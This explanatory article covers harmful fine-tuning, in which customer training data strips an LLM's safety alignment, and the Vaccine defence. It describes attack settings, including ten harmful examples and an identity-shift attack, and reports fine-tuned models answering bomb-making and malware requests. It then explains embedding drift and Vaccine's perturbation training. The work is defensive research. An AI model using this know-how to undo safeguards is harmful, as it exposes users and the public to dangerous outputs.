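# Perturbation-aware alignment against harmful fine-tuning: Vaccine, T-Vaccine, Booster and their limits

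## How customer fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training

In fine-tuning as a service, a company that owns a language model trains it further on data a customer uploads, then hosts the customised copy. A bank might upload a thousand customer-service exchanges and get a model that answers in the bank's style. Before offering the model, the company puts it through safety alignment, which trains it to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. Training on the customer's data then changes the aligned model and can undo that alignment.

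A few harmful training examples can be enough to undo a model's safety training. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public interface. Ten examples, at a cost of about $0.20, broke the model's safeguards, according to the group's 2024 policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The model then complied with requests for bomb-making instructions and malware, although the group had never trained it on those tasks. They concluded that fine-tuning had only removed the refusals that kept existing behaviour hidden, and had added no new behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes similar results from other groups, one using 100 malicious examples and another using 340 examples on GPT-4.

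Researchers use the term harmful fine-tuning for fine-tuning that undoes a model's safety training. Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster, three defences first published in 2024, try to prevent this by changing the safety alignment stage so that its effects are harder to undo.

### Two rounds of training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by matrices of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its attention module mixes in information from the surrounding tokens. The vector that a layer outputs for a token is a hidden embedding. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) uses the term specifically for the output of each attention layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token, so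 whether it starts a reply with a refusal or with instructions depends on what these vectors encode.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example prompts paired with the desired answers. For each small batch of examples, the training program computes a loss, which is high when the model gives the desired answers low probability. It then computes the gradient g of that loss and moves the weights w a short distance against it, to w − ηg, where η is the learning rate. Providers often also use reinforcement learning from human feedback for safety alignment, but the Vaccine experiments use SFT alone.

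Customer fine-tuning uses the same update rule as alignment, but it trains on whatever the customer uploaded instead of harmful prompts paired with safe answers, and its loss has no term for safety. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) therefore makes weight changes that raise the probability of the customer's answers even if they also make refusals less likely.

Most of the experiments on these defences use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, to save computation. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 (the rank in the Vaccine experiments) have 65,536 between them. Huang and colleagues train one such adaptor on the alignment data, merge it into the model, and then train a second one on the customer's data. Freezing W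 does not protect the alignment, because a small BA can still shift the hidden embeddings of harmful prompts, an effect Huang and colleagues call embedding drift.

### What the attacker may do

In the threat model, a customer uploads n examples. A share p of them, called the harmful ratio, are harmful prompts with compliant answers, and the rest belong to an ordinary task. The provider trains the model on all of them and hosts the result. The Vaccine paper's default setting is n = 1,000 and p = 0.1, or 100 harmful examples and 900 benign ones. The attacker controls only the uploaded data. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes this as black-box access, in contrast to attacks by people who can edit the weights directly.

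*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes that the harmful and benign data cannot be separated, so the provider trains on everything. This seems fair when a few examples in a thousand are harmful. It is less plausible when a fifth of the file is harmful, and *Vaccine* argues that screening would catch such files more easily. Vaccine's own defence also weakens on these files.

The attack budget also includes the number of training steps and the learning rate. The Vaccine experiments use a learning rate of 0.00001 for the customer's fine-tuning, a hundredth of the rate used during alignment. Huang and colleagues chose it because higher rates strengthened the harmful effect without improving performance on the customer's task. That choice makes sense for a provider who controls the learning rate, but it is a mild test of a defence, since an attacker with any say over the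 rate would want a higher one.

### Measuring the damage

Researchers in this area usually report two numbers for a fine-tuned model. The harmful score is the percentage of its answers to unseen harmful prompts that a separate moderation model labels unsafe, so lower is better. Fine-tune accuracy is the model's accuracy on the customer's own task. The Vaccine experiments compute the harmful score on 500 prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions with safe and unsafe answers, and in most cases compute accuracy on 500 test items from the task. With 500 prompts and a score near 50, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gap of two or three points between methods is by itself weak evidence that one is better.

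The figures below come from the Vaccine paper. The model is Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, and the customer's task is SST2, in which the model labels a sentence's sentiment as positive or negative.

| Harmful ratio p | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, no alignment | 34.2 | 65.6 | 81.0 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Harmful score, SFT alignment | 48.6 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
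| Fine-tune accuracy, no alignment | 95.6 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 94.6 | 94.4 |
| Fine-tune accuracy, SFT alignment | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 94.2 |

As the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data rises from zero to 20%, the aligned model's harmful score rises by 11.4 points, while its accuracy stays between 94.2% and 94.8%. A customer or provider who checked only task accuracy would miss the problem, because the test set contains only film-review sentences, and learning to comply with harmful requests does not interfere with labelling film reviews.

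Broader tests of ability don't detect the damage either. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, a 2026 conference paper, Pandey, Simko and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a harmful dataset and then attacked it with jailbreaks, prompts that an algorithm optimises to get past refusals. The attacks' average success rate rose from 18.8% to 61.7%. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, fell only from 68.0 to 66.5, and its score on school mathematics rose slightly.

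Even when the customer data is clean, the aligned model in the table gives unsafe answers to almost half of the harmful prompts. Few providers would sell such a model, so the harmful scores are better evidence of how the methods rank than of how a commercial model would behave.

The unaligned model's score of 34.2 is even odder because it makes a model with no safety training look safer than an aligned one. Huang and colleagues explain the cause in an appendix. After fine-tuning only on sentiment labels, the model answered every question with one word. When asked where to buy a slave, it replied "market", which the moderation model classed as harmless. The same model had scored 72.6 before any fine-tuning. A low harmful score can therefore come from a model that has lost the ability to answer, so anyone who reports one should read a sample of the answers.

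### Whether harmless data also erodes safety

Qi and colleagues also claimed, in their brief for Stanford HAI, that fine-tuning on entirely benign, commonly used datasets compromised safety "to some extent". This claim is still in dispute, but if it is right, a customer could weaken a model by accident.

The appendix to the Vaccine paper disputes an earlier group's report that benign fine-tuning causes "a consistent degradation of safety across all evaluated cases". It proposes the weaker claim that benign fine-tuning may or may not degrade safety, depending on the model and the dataset. In support, Huang and colleagues report that fine-tuning on clean data did not effectively break the alignment on any of three tasks. The Booster paper, from the same laboratory, adds that training an aligned Llama2-7B on SST2 alone barely changed its harmful score, while training it on purely harmful data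 raised the score substantially.

This evidence is narrow because fine-tuning on SST2 taught the unaligned model to answer in single words, which makes the dataset a poor test of whether benign data weakens refusals. SST2 also differs from the conversations that customers upload to fine-tune a chat assistant.

Pandey and colleagues used more suitable data. Training on Alpaca, a large dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the average success rate of jailbreaks by 1.6 points. Small engineering, legal and cybersecurity datasets raised it by 1.2 to 2.9 points, and two harmful datasets raised it by 23.7 and 42.9 points. All their scores for single attacks are consistent with a test of 80 prompts, so a rise of 2.5 points would mean that an attack succeeded on two more prompts. Benign data therefore had little effect on this model that could be distinguished from noise.

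Li and colleagues ran attacks and defences from many papers under one protocol and report that fine-tuning on purely benign samples can compromise models that are already instruction-tuned and aligned. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) studied three models that take speech as input and found that fine-tuning on benign recordings raised the jailbreak success rate from single digits to as much as 87.12%. Those recordings were selected with a proximity filter, so the result is weak evidence about an average upload. The kind of recording that did the most harm depended on the design of the model's audio encoder.

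The choice of training examples seems to explain much of the disagreement. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes work by He and colleagues, who searched ordinary datasets for the benign examples that most resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations or gradients. They found that training on those examples degraded safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations. Some concern the model, whose alignment may govern only the first few tokens of an answer or sit in a small fraction of the weights, where almost any training can disturb it. Others concern the data, such as how similar the customer's examples are to those in the alignment set.

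The Vaccine appendix was right that the effect varies with model and dataset. This variation gives a provider little protection, because the customer chooses the dataset. A sound evaluation includes a run on conversational data with no harmful examples (p = 0) and compares the result with the same model before fine-tuning.

### What the defender has, and when it can act

The defender in these papers is the provider. It has an alignment dataset of harmful prompts paired with safe answers, 2,000 of them in the Vaccine experiments. Booster also needs a harmful dataset, which pairs harmful prompts with harmful answers, to simulate an attack. It uses 5,000 examples of each kind. Both kinds are publicly available, so it is realistic to assume the provider has them. The provider can't see the customer's data during alignment because no customer has uploaded anything yet. This rules out some older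 methods from research on forgetting in neural networks, which use data from the second round of training to adjust the first.

A provider can intervene at three points:

- During alignment, before any customer arrives. Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster belong here.
- During the customer's fine-tuning, for instance by mixing safe examples into the upload or by penalising changes to weights that matter for alignment.
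- After fine-tuning, by repairing the finished model. Safe LoRA and Antidote are examples.

The argument for defending a model during alignment is that it saves computation. If a defence adds computation C to each customer's fine-tuning job, then K jobs require K × C extra. A defence applied during alignment adds its overhead once, and every later customer starts from the same hardened model. Spread over thousands of jobs, even a large overhead is small per customer. But it recurs with every new base model, which matters for a provider that replaces its models every few months.

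Alignment-stage defences are applied before fine-tuning, so they have to work against data, learning rates and numbers of steps that the provider can only guess at. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in the Booster paper that other researchers had already broken two earlier defences of this kind, RepNoise and TAR, in some attack settings. The survey by Li and colleagues found that defences confined to one phase rarely generalise to attacks from another.

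### What providers offer and check in late 2026

The market for customer fine-tuning has shrunk since these defences appeared. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs from those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models.

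Other companies still offer fine-tuning. In April 2026, Microsoft made fine-tuning of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, available in more than 13 regions of its Azure cloud (Microsoft, 2026). Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* documents a similar service for Google's models, with an optional evaluation at the end of a job.

OpenAI and Microsoft both say they screen customer fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide says the company tests each finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. OpenAI also appears to check training files. *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on its developer forum, quotes an error message rejecting a file for containing too many examples that violate policy. The customer said that the file was clean and that OpenAI's own moderation model had flagged none of it, which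 suggests that filters can also reject legitimate work.

Microsoft checks the data before training and the model afterward. Under its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when the models on offer were GPT-4o and GPT-4, a job fails if the data contains violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content above a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and withholds it if too many answers are harmful. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

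*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists the same two checks as current practice, along with moderation of the model's answers. These measures are applied to each job or each answer, whereas an alignment-stage defence would come before all of them. *Safety Offset Learning* also describes attacks that the data filter can miss because every training example looks innocuous on its own. For those attacks, the provider depends on its test of the finished model, which covers only the prompts someone thought to include.

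## Measuring embedding drift and what it explains

Vaccine is based on Huang and colleagues' hypothesis that harmful fine-tuning works by moving the hidden embeddings of harmful prompts away from where safety alignment had put them. Once the embeddings have moved far enough, they may no longer encode what the later layers need to produce a refusal. Anyone who has the model from before and after fine-tuning can measure this movement, called embedding drift. It is much harder to show that drift causes the loss of safety, and several later studies suggest that the drift's direction and location matter more than its size.

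### How to measure drift

Embedding drift is the L2 distance between the hidden embeddings of the same alignment data before and after fine-tuning. To get the L2 distance between two vectors, subtract one from the other, square each entry of the result, add up the squares and take the square root. The measurement has four steps:

1. Save a copy of the model after safety alignment and before the customer's fine-tuning. If alignment used its own LoRA adaptor, merge that adaptor first, or the comparison will also count the changes that alignment made.
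2. Choose a fixed set of alignment examples and run each one through both copies, with the same prompt template and with dropout (the random switching-off of parts of the network during training) disabled. Feed in the safe answer along with the prompt. If each model writes its own answer, the tokens won't match.
3. Record the output of every attention layer for every token.
4. Subtract the two outputs for each token and take the L2 norm of the difference.

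The Vaccine paper's definition of drift does not specify how to combine results across tokens and layers, and the choice greatly changes the number. Suppose every entry of every 4,096-entry embedding shifts by 0.01. The drift for one token at one layer is 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64. Joining the embeddings of 100 tokens across 32 layers into one vector gives 0.64 × √3,200, or about 36, for the same change. Drift figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same method of combining results.

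Averaging drift over tokens and reporting each layer separately shows which layers' embeddings move most. Dividing by the length of the original embedding makes layers easier to compare. Repeating the measurement on ordinary prompts provides a baseline, because all fine-tuning moves embeddings to some extent.

### Why a weight change moves the embeddings

Huang and colleagues treat an attention layer as a single matrix W, which turns an input x into the output Wx. If fine-tuning adds ΔW to the matrix, the output becomes

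(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx.

The embedding has shifted by ΔWx, and the drift is the length of that vector. With LoRA, ΔW is the product BA of two thin matrices.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its weight matrix W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). The input x = (1, 2) gives the output (2, 2). If fine-tuning adds a ΔW with rows (0.3, 0) and (−0.4, 0), then ΔWx = (0.3, −0.4), the new output is (2.3, 1.6), and the drift is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Drift depends on the prompts as well as the weights. The same ΔW causes no drift for the input (0, 2), because that input's first entry is zero and only the first column of ΔW is non-zero.

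The example also shows why the size of the drift might be misleading. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever the first output is above 1.8. After the change above, the first output is 2.3, so the model still refuses. If ΔW had the opposite sign, the drift would still be 0.5, but the output would be (1.7, 2.4) and the model would comply. With a shift of (0, 3), the drift would be six times as large and the model would still refuse.

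In a real model, each layer also receives inputs that earlier layers have shifted. If the input moves from x to x + δ, the output moves by ΔWx + Wδ + ΔWδ, so a layer's output will drift even if its weights never change. The derivation explains why fine-tuning causes drift, but it doesn't show whether drift causes harm.

### What happened on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues recorded the embedding drift and the alignment loss (the model's loss on its alignment dataset) in their SST2 runs at different harmful ratios. For the SFT model, the drift, the alignment loss and the harmful score all rose with the harmful ratio.

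They also tracked both quantities during a run at the default setting. The SFT model's drift began to climb at about step 1,000, and its alignment loss rose after about step 1,500. The 4,000-step run made 20 passes over 1,000 examples in batches of five, so the model had seen every harmful example five times before its drift increased. The learning rate peaked at about step 400, so a slow warm-up does not explain the delay. The model aligned with Vaccine drifted less and kept a low alignment loss.

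The order of events fits the idea that drift precedes damage, but a loss near zero is slow to show damage. In one run with almost no artificial perturbation during alignment, the alignment loss started at 0.0040. A token with that loss has a margin of about 5.5 over all the alternatives in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Cutting the margin by one point raises the loss only to about 0.011, which would hardly show on a chart that later reaches 0.04. Drift could therefore appear to lead the loss by 500 steps even if the same weight updates caused both from the start.

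Alignment loss is also only loosely related to harm. Huang and colleagues aligned two models with different perturbation intensities. After fine-tuning, the models had alignment losses of 0.0437 and 0.0075, yet both had a harmful score of 54.4. Alignment loss measures how well a model still fits its alignment examples, while the harmful score is based on prompts outside its training data.

### Is drift the cause?

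The Vaccine paper is inconsistent about how strongly it claims that embedding drift causes harmful behaviour. The abstract calls drift "a probable cause", and the list of contributions identifies it as the cause. Where the evidence appears, Huang and colleagues "conjecture" that drift is the cause, because it follows the same trend as the harmful score. "Conjecture" is the accurate word, since more harmful data means more training towards harmful answers, which would raise drift and the harmful score together whether or not one caused the other.

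One of their own comparisons shows that drift cannot rank models by safety. The unaligned Llama2-7B drifted less than the SFT model, yet at a harmful ratio of 0.1 its harmful score was more than 20 points higher. The unaligned model started with almost no safety to lose, so this result doesn't refute the conjecture, but it does mean that a drift figure is informative only alongside the starting model's harmful score.

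Vaccine's results are weaker evidence than they seem that embedding drift causes harm. Vaccine lowered both drift and harm, but it changed the whole safety alignment stage, so the model entered fine-tuning with different weights and embeddings and had slightly lower task accuracy afterwards. Any of these changes could have reduced the harm, with the smaller drift as a by-product.

In one sense, drift has to be involved, because the answer to a prompt couldn't change if every hidden embedding and the final step that turns embeddings into words stayed exactly the same. The dispute is over whether a small drift means a small loss of safety.

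In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting how far its representations could move from those of the aligned model. Between steps 120 and 480, the drift stayed near 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Ordinary training on a benign task produced more drift. A vector can change a great deal while staying at a fixed distance from its starting point, so steady drift does not mean that the representations have stopped changing.

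This is good evidence that low drift does not guarantee safety. It is less damaging to Vaccine itself, which tries to make the model tolerate drift rather than limit it during fine-tuning. The test was also artificial, because a customer who controls only the uploaded data can't add a drift limit to the provider's training. The experiment therefore shows what is possible, but not what happens in an ordinary attack. Lu and colleagues were also arguing for a rival defence.

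Their rival defence works by penalising drift, which makes drift's role harder to interpret. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty on the squared L2 distance between the old and new embeddings of a few harmful prompts, measured at the last token of one chosen layer. On Llama 3.1 8B with SST2, the harmful score was 67.8 without the penalty, 76.8 with it at layer 2, 55.9 at layer 30, and 5.8 at layer 32, the final layer.

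Some of that success is almost automatic, because the final embedding determines the probabilities of the next word, so keeping it from changing on a prompt also preserves the start of the answer. It is more surprising that eight prompts were enough to protect the model on 1,000 others. Lu and colleagues found that the final embeddings of harmful prompts lay close together, which would explain why fixing a few also fixed the rest. The failures at earlier layers suggest that the layers after the penalty can learn to produce harmful answers from embeddings that have barely moved. If so, drift matters much more at some layers than at others, and an average over all layers can hide the drift that matters most.

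### Two attacks with different drift

In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) give a finer account of where refusals break. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways, using only ten training examples each time. One attack trained the model on harmful instructions with compliant answers. The other used no explicitly harmful requests and trained the model to take on a new identity and begin its answers by introducing itself. GPT-4 rated harmfulness on a five-point scale, and each attack raised the model's score from close to 1 to about 4.5.

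The explicit attack and the identity attack produced about equally harmful models, but the embeddings drifted differently. Leong and colleagues measured the Euclidean (L2) distance between the attacked and aligned models' embeddings at each layer. The explicit attack moved the embeddings of harmful prompts much further than those of harmless ones. The identity attack moved both by similar amounts, roughly as far as the explicit attack had moved the harmless prompts. Judging the models by their drift on harmful prompts would have underestimated the identity attack.

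To find out where refusals were failing, the researchers divided a refusal into three stages: recognising that a request is harmful, starting the answer with a refusal, and completing the refusal without giving unsafe content.

For the recognition stage, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts by their embeddings. In the aligned model, the probe worked well from about layer 14 onwards. In the model that had undergone the explicit attack, its performance dropped sharply after layer 19. In the identity-shifted model, it worked almost as well as before, so that model still distinguished harmful requests but answered them anyway. The explicitly attacked model may still encode harmfulness along another direction, which the probe could miss because they fitted it to the aligned model.

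Both attacks made the model less likely to open with a refusal. The logit of "Sorry" as the first word fell by 10.3 under the explicit attack and by 5.1 under the identity attack, while words such as "Here" and "To" became more likely. The largest contribution to these shifts came from the last layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately after attention. Vaccine's drift measurement covers only attention outputs. The last MLP comes after the last attention output, so a change in its weights can alter the answer without adding to the measured drift.

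Neither model could reliably finish a refusal. Even when Leong and colleagues started the answer with up to 50 tokens of a genuine refusal, the models still gave unsafe answers about half as often as they did without it. The identity-shifted model did worse. These results come from one model and ten examples per attack, but they are enough to show that equally harmful models can fail in different ways.

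### Measuring direction instead of size

If direction matters more than distance, a better measurement would track movement along the directions the model uses for refusal. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, did this for four models they had trained on mathematics or programming. For each of seven concepts, including refusal, they averaged the embeddings of two contrasting sets of examples and measured the distance between the averages. They then divided the distance after fine-tuning by the distance before. A ratio below 1 means the model separates the two sets less clearly after fine-tuning.

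For refusal, changes in this ratio correlated with changes in behaviour at 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.92). The overall distance from the original model was less informative. It kept growing throughout training, even where behaviour got worse early on and then partly recovered, so a provider who tracked only that distance would have missed the recovery.

These are still correlations, and the data points are checkpoints of trained models, some of which presumably come from the same run and are therefore not independent. The sign of the correlation also varied, with negative values for sycophancy (−0.78) and power-seeking (−0.95). Anyone who uses such a ratio as a warning signal first has to check which way it moves when behaviour gets worse.

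*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses another directional measure. At each layer, it takes the direction from a base model's embeddings to those of its instruction-tuned version, and measures how far along that direction a further fine-tuned model lies. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the model had lost some of the shift that alignment had produced. L2 distance cannot show this because it measures how far the embeddings moved, but not whether they moved back towards the unaligned state or further away from it. However, instruction tuning also teaches format and style, so the direction does not reflect safety alone.

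Large drift can occur even during safety training. *DataRx* (2026) reports training three models on safety data that a scoring method had ranked either high or low. The high-ranked data generally moved the embeddings of harmful prompts further.

One study, by Pandey and colleagues, tried to estimate a causal effect using mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. They estimated that 93% of the effect of toxic training prompts on jailbreak success passed through drift. For toxic training responses the figure was 10%, and the estimate of the remaining direct effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero (p = 0.588).

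However, they measured a different kind of drift, the angle between each checkpoint's embeddings and those from 50 steps earlier. This measures how fast the representation was changing direction, not how far it had moved from the aligned model. The analysis also compared only six datasets, which differed in many ways. Mediation analysis can identify a causal effect only if nothing else causes both the drift and the harm, but the harmful content of the training data plausibly causes both.

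### Explanations based on the weights

Other researchers look for the cause in the weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open models and checked how many harmful requests each model answered. Small changes made almost no difference. Beyond a certain size, safety collapsed, while scores on ordinary knowledge questions declined gradually. The paper calls the safe region around an aligned model its safety basin.

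On this account, harmful fine-tuning moves the model out of the basin. Fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B-chat on 10 harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0.2% to 85.2%, and 100 examples raised it to 95.4%. When Peng and colleagues added 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones, the share stayed at 0.2% and the model remained inside the basin.

The basin helps illustrate why safety can fail suddenly, but it has limits as an explanation. Peng and colleagues mapped it by perturbing the model's weights in random directions, then plotted fine-tuning along the line from the aligned model to the fine-tuned one. Any line from a safe model to an unsafe one has to cross a boundary somewhere, so the plot can't show why training moved the weights in that direction.

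Like embedding drift, the distance that weights move doesn't reliably distinguish harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning. When Lu and colleagues limited this distance, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73 while the distance went from 0.90 to 0.88. Benign training moved the weights by more than 2. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a lower bound on safety after fine-tuning from the size of the basin and the distance the weights move. Such a bound can reassure a provider when the movement is small, but it can't be used to distinguish a harmful large movement from a harmless one.

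Safety may depend on a small part of the weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. *SafeTune* (2026) summarises work that places safety in a low-rank subspace of the weights, a small set of directions that ordinary training can overwrite. It also cites a contrary finding that no such subspace cleanly separates safety from general ability.

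Lu and colleagues argue that harmful directions are everywhere. They restricted fine-tuning to a rank-1 LoRA with A random and frozen, so that only B could change, and harmful behaviour returned in every trial. But the embedding shift derived above is BAx. Since Ax is a single number, the shift always points along B, which training was free to choose. The experiment therefore shows that an attack can work with a random choice of which inputs trigger the shift, but not that the shift's direction is unimportant.

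### An experiment to separate cause from symptom

To settle the question, someone would have to change the embeddings directly without changing the weights. Activation patching can do this by replacing an embedding inside a running model with one from another run. Leong and colleagues used it to swap embeddings between harmful and harmless prompts, but it could also swap them between the aligned model and the fine-tuned one.

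A researcher can test whether embedding drift causes the harm by giving an unseen harmful prompt to a model whose alignment harmful fine-tuning has broken. At one middle layer, the researcher replaces the model's embeddings for the whole prompt with those of the aligned model, and the remaining fine-tuned layers generate the answer. If refusals return, the damage passed through the embeddings at that layer. If they don't, the fault lies in the later layers, and the drift at that point was a symptom. The final layer is a poor choice because a swap there restores the aligned model's next word by construction.

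The experimenter can then run the test in the other direction by adding the drift vector to the embeddings of the intact aligned model. This needs two controls with the same L2 norm: a random vector and the drift vector from a benign fine-tuning run. If all three vectors make the model comply, the size of the drift matters, as the simple version of the conjecture implies. If only the harmful drift vector does, direction matters and the L2 norm is a poor substitute for it. The experimenter should score whole answers, since the attacked models in Leong's study often abandoned a refusal halfway through.

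An experiment that takes less compute could test Vaccine's own mechanism. It would fine-tune an SFT model and a Vaccine model on the same harmful data, save checkpoints often, and compare how much each model's harmful score has risen since fine-tuning began at checkpoints with equal drift. If Vaccine works only by reducing drift, the rises should match. If the Vaccine model's score has risen less, the model has learned to tolerate drift, which is the goal of Vaccine's training. Because of sampling error on 500 test prompts, detecting a modest effect would require several runs or more prompts.

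## Aligning a model with Vaccine

Vaccine changes how the provider trains the model on its alignment dataset. At every training step, it shifts the hidden embeddings in the direction that most weakens the safe answer, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the safe answer anyway. If harmful fine-tuning later moves the embeddings in a similar way, the model should still refuse. The customer's fine-tuning job stays the same, and the finished model runs without the shift.

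### The objective

Let J(w, ε) be the average loss on the alignment dataset when the model has weights w and the program adds a shift ε to its embeddings. Ordinary SFT minimises J(w, 0). Vaccine minimises the loss under the worst shift of limited size:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of J(w, ε) ]

The shift ε = (ε_1, …, ε_L) has one part for each of the model's L attention layers, with ε_l added to the output of layer l. The inner maximisation finds the shift that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation finds weights that keep the loss low despite that shift.

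The perturbation intensity ρ limits the combined L2 norm of the shifts at all layers, √(‖ε_1‖² + … + ‖ε_L‖²), so a larger shift at one layer leaves less room for shifts at the others.

### Finding the worst shift in one step

Finding the exact worst shift would take a long search at every training step. Huang and colleagues approximate it with a single gradient. Let g_l be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of layer l. For small shifts, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

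J(w, ε) ≈ J(w, 0) + ε_1·g_1 + … + ε_L·g_L,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Only the dot products depend on ε. Joining all the shifts into one long vector ε, and all the gradients into one long vector g, turns their sum into ε·g. Hölder's inequality, which for the L2 norm is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then sets a ceiling:

ε·g ≤ ‖ε‖ ‖g‖ ≤ ρ‖g‖.

The shift ε = ρg/‖g‖ reaches this ceiling. Its length is ρ, and its dot product with g is ρ‖g‖²/‖g‖ = ρ‖g‖. The part for layer l is

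ε_l = ρ g_l / ‖(g_1, …, g_L)‖.

Suppose a model has two layers with two-entry embeddings, the gradients are (3, 0) and (0, 4), and ρ = 2. The joint norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the shifts are 2 × (3, 0)/5 = (1.2, 0) and 2 × (0, 4)/5 = (0, 1.6). Their combined length is √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2, the maximum that ρ allows. The predicted rise in loss is 1.2 × 3 + 1.6 × 4 = 10. If only the second layer, which has the larger gradient, were shifted by the full length of 2, the predicted rise would be 2 × 4 = 8.

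The same value of ρ can mean different total shifts in different papers, because Vaccine applies ρ to the joint norm across layers. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) reuses Vaccine's step but scales each layer's shift to length ρ separately. In the example, this rule gives (2, 0) and (0, 2), with a combined length of 2.83 and a predicted rise of 14. On a model with 32 layers, the combined length would be √32 × ρ, so the paper's ρ = 2 corresponds to about ρ = 11.3 in Vaccine. The rule also shifts every layer by the same length, whereas Vaccine puts more of the shift in the layers where the loss is most sensitive.

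Dividing by the norm also keeps the shift at length ρ throughout training, even though the gradients shrink as the model learns its alignment examples.

The linear approximation gets worse at that stage, however. For example, a model choosing between a refusal token and one alternative with a margin of 5.5 logits has a loss of about 0.004. If a shift cuts the margin by 2, the linear formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.008, but it actually rises by 0.026. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the increase by a factor of about three. In a deep network it can also get the direction wrong, because a shift at an early layer changes the inputs of all later layers and the formula ignores how those changes interact. Vaccine therefore trains against a good estimate of the worst shift rather than the exact one.

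### One training step

Vaccine runs every batch through the model twice:

1. Draw a batch of harmful prompts with safe answers. Huang and colleagues used five examples per batch.
2. Run the batch forward and backward through the model and store the gradient of the loss at each attention layer's output. Don't update the weights yet.
3. Compute the joint norm and the shifts ε_l. Attach a forward hook to each attention layer, a small function that adds ε_l to the layer's output.
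4. Run the same batch forward and backward again with the hooks in place. This gives the gradient of the shifted loss with respect to the weights.
5. Remove the hooks and update the weights with the gradient from step 4.

The public code from Huang and colleagues does this by adding a few calls to a standard Hugging Face training program.

Two details are easy to get wrong when reimplementing the method. The PyTorch library adds each new gradient to the old one, so the program has to clear the weight gradients after step 2. Otherwise the update mixes the gradients of the shifted and ordinary losses. The adaptors in the Vaccine experiments also used a dropout rate of 0.1. Unless the program uses the same random seed for both passes, dropout switches off different parts of the network in each, so the program computes the shift on one network and applies it to a slightly different one.

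Huang and colleagues trained for 50 passes over 2,000 examples, or 20,000 steps, at a learning rate of 0.001. They chose settings that brought the alignment loss down to around 0.01. With a lower learning rate or larger batches, training tended to get stuck at a high loss, more often with Vaccine than with SFT. The survey by Li and colleagues also warns that a poorly chosen ρ can make training unstable or the defence ineffective. When a Vaccine model performs badly, it therefore helps to check the final alignment loss before concluding that the method doesn't work.

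### One LoRA adaptor or two

After alignment, the provider can merge the LoRA adaptor into the model and train a new one on the customer's data, or it can keep training the same adaptor. Huang and colleagues call these designs Double-LoRA and Single-LoRA, and used Double-LoRA for their main results. They compared the two on SST2, on AGNEWS, where the model sorts news articles into four categories, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are the harmful scores:

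| Method | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, one adaptor | 58.2 | 59.0 | 70.6 |
| SFT, two adaptors | 55.7 | 53.4 | 77.6 |
| Vaccine, one adaptor | 55.2 | 53.4 | 68.4 |
| Vaccine, two adaptors | 48.9 | 47.8 | 69.4 |

Using two adaptors instead of one lowered the harmful score on both classification tasks and reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 points. On GSM8K, one adaptor gave lower harmful scores and, for Vaccine, slightly higher accuracy. The better design depends on the task, and a provider that can't predict its customers' tasks has some reason to prefer two adaptors.

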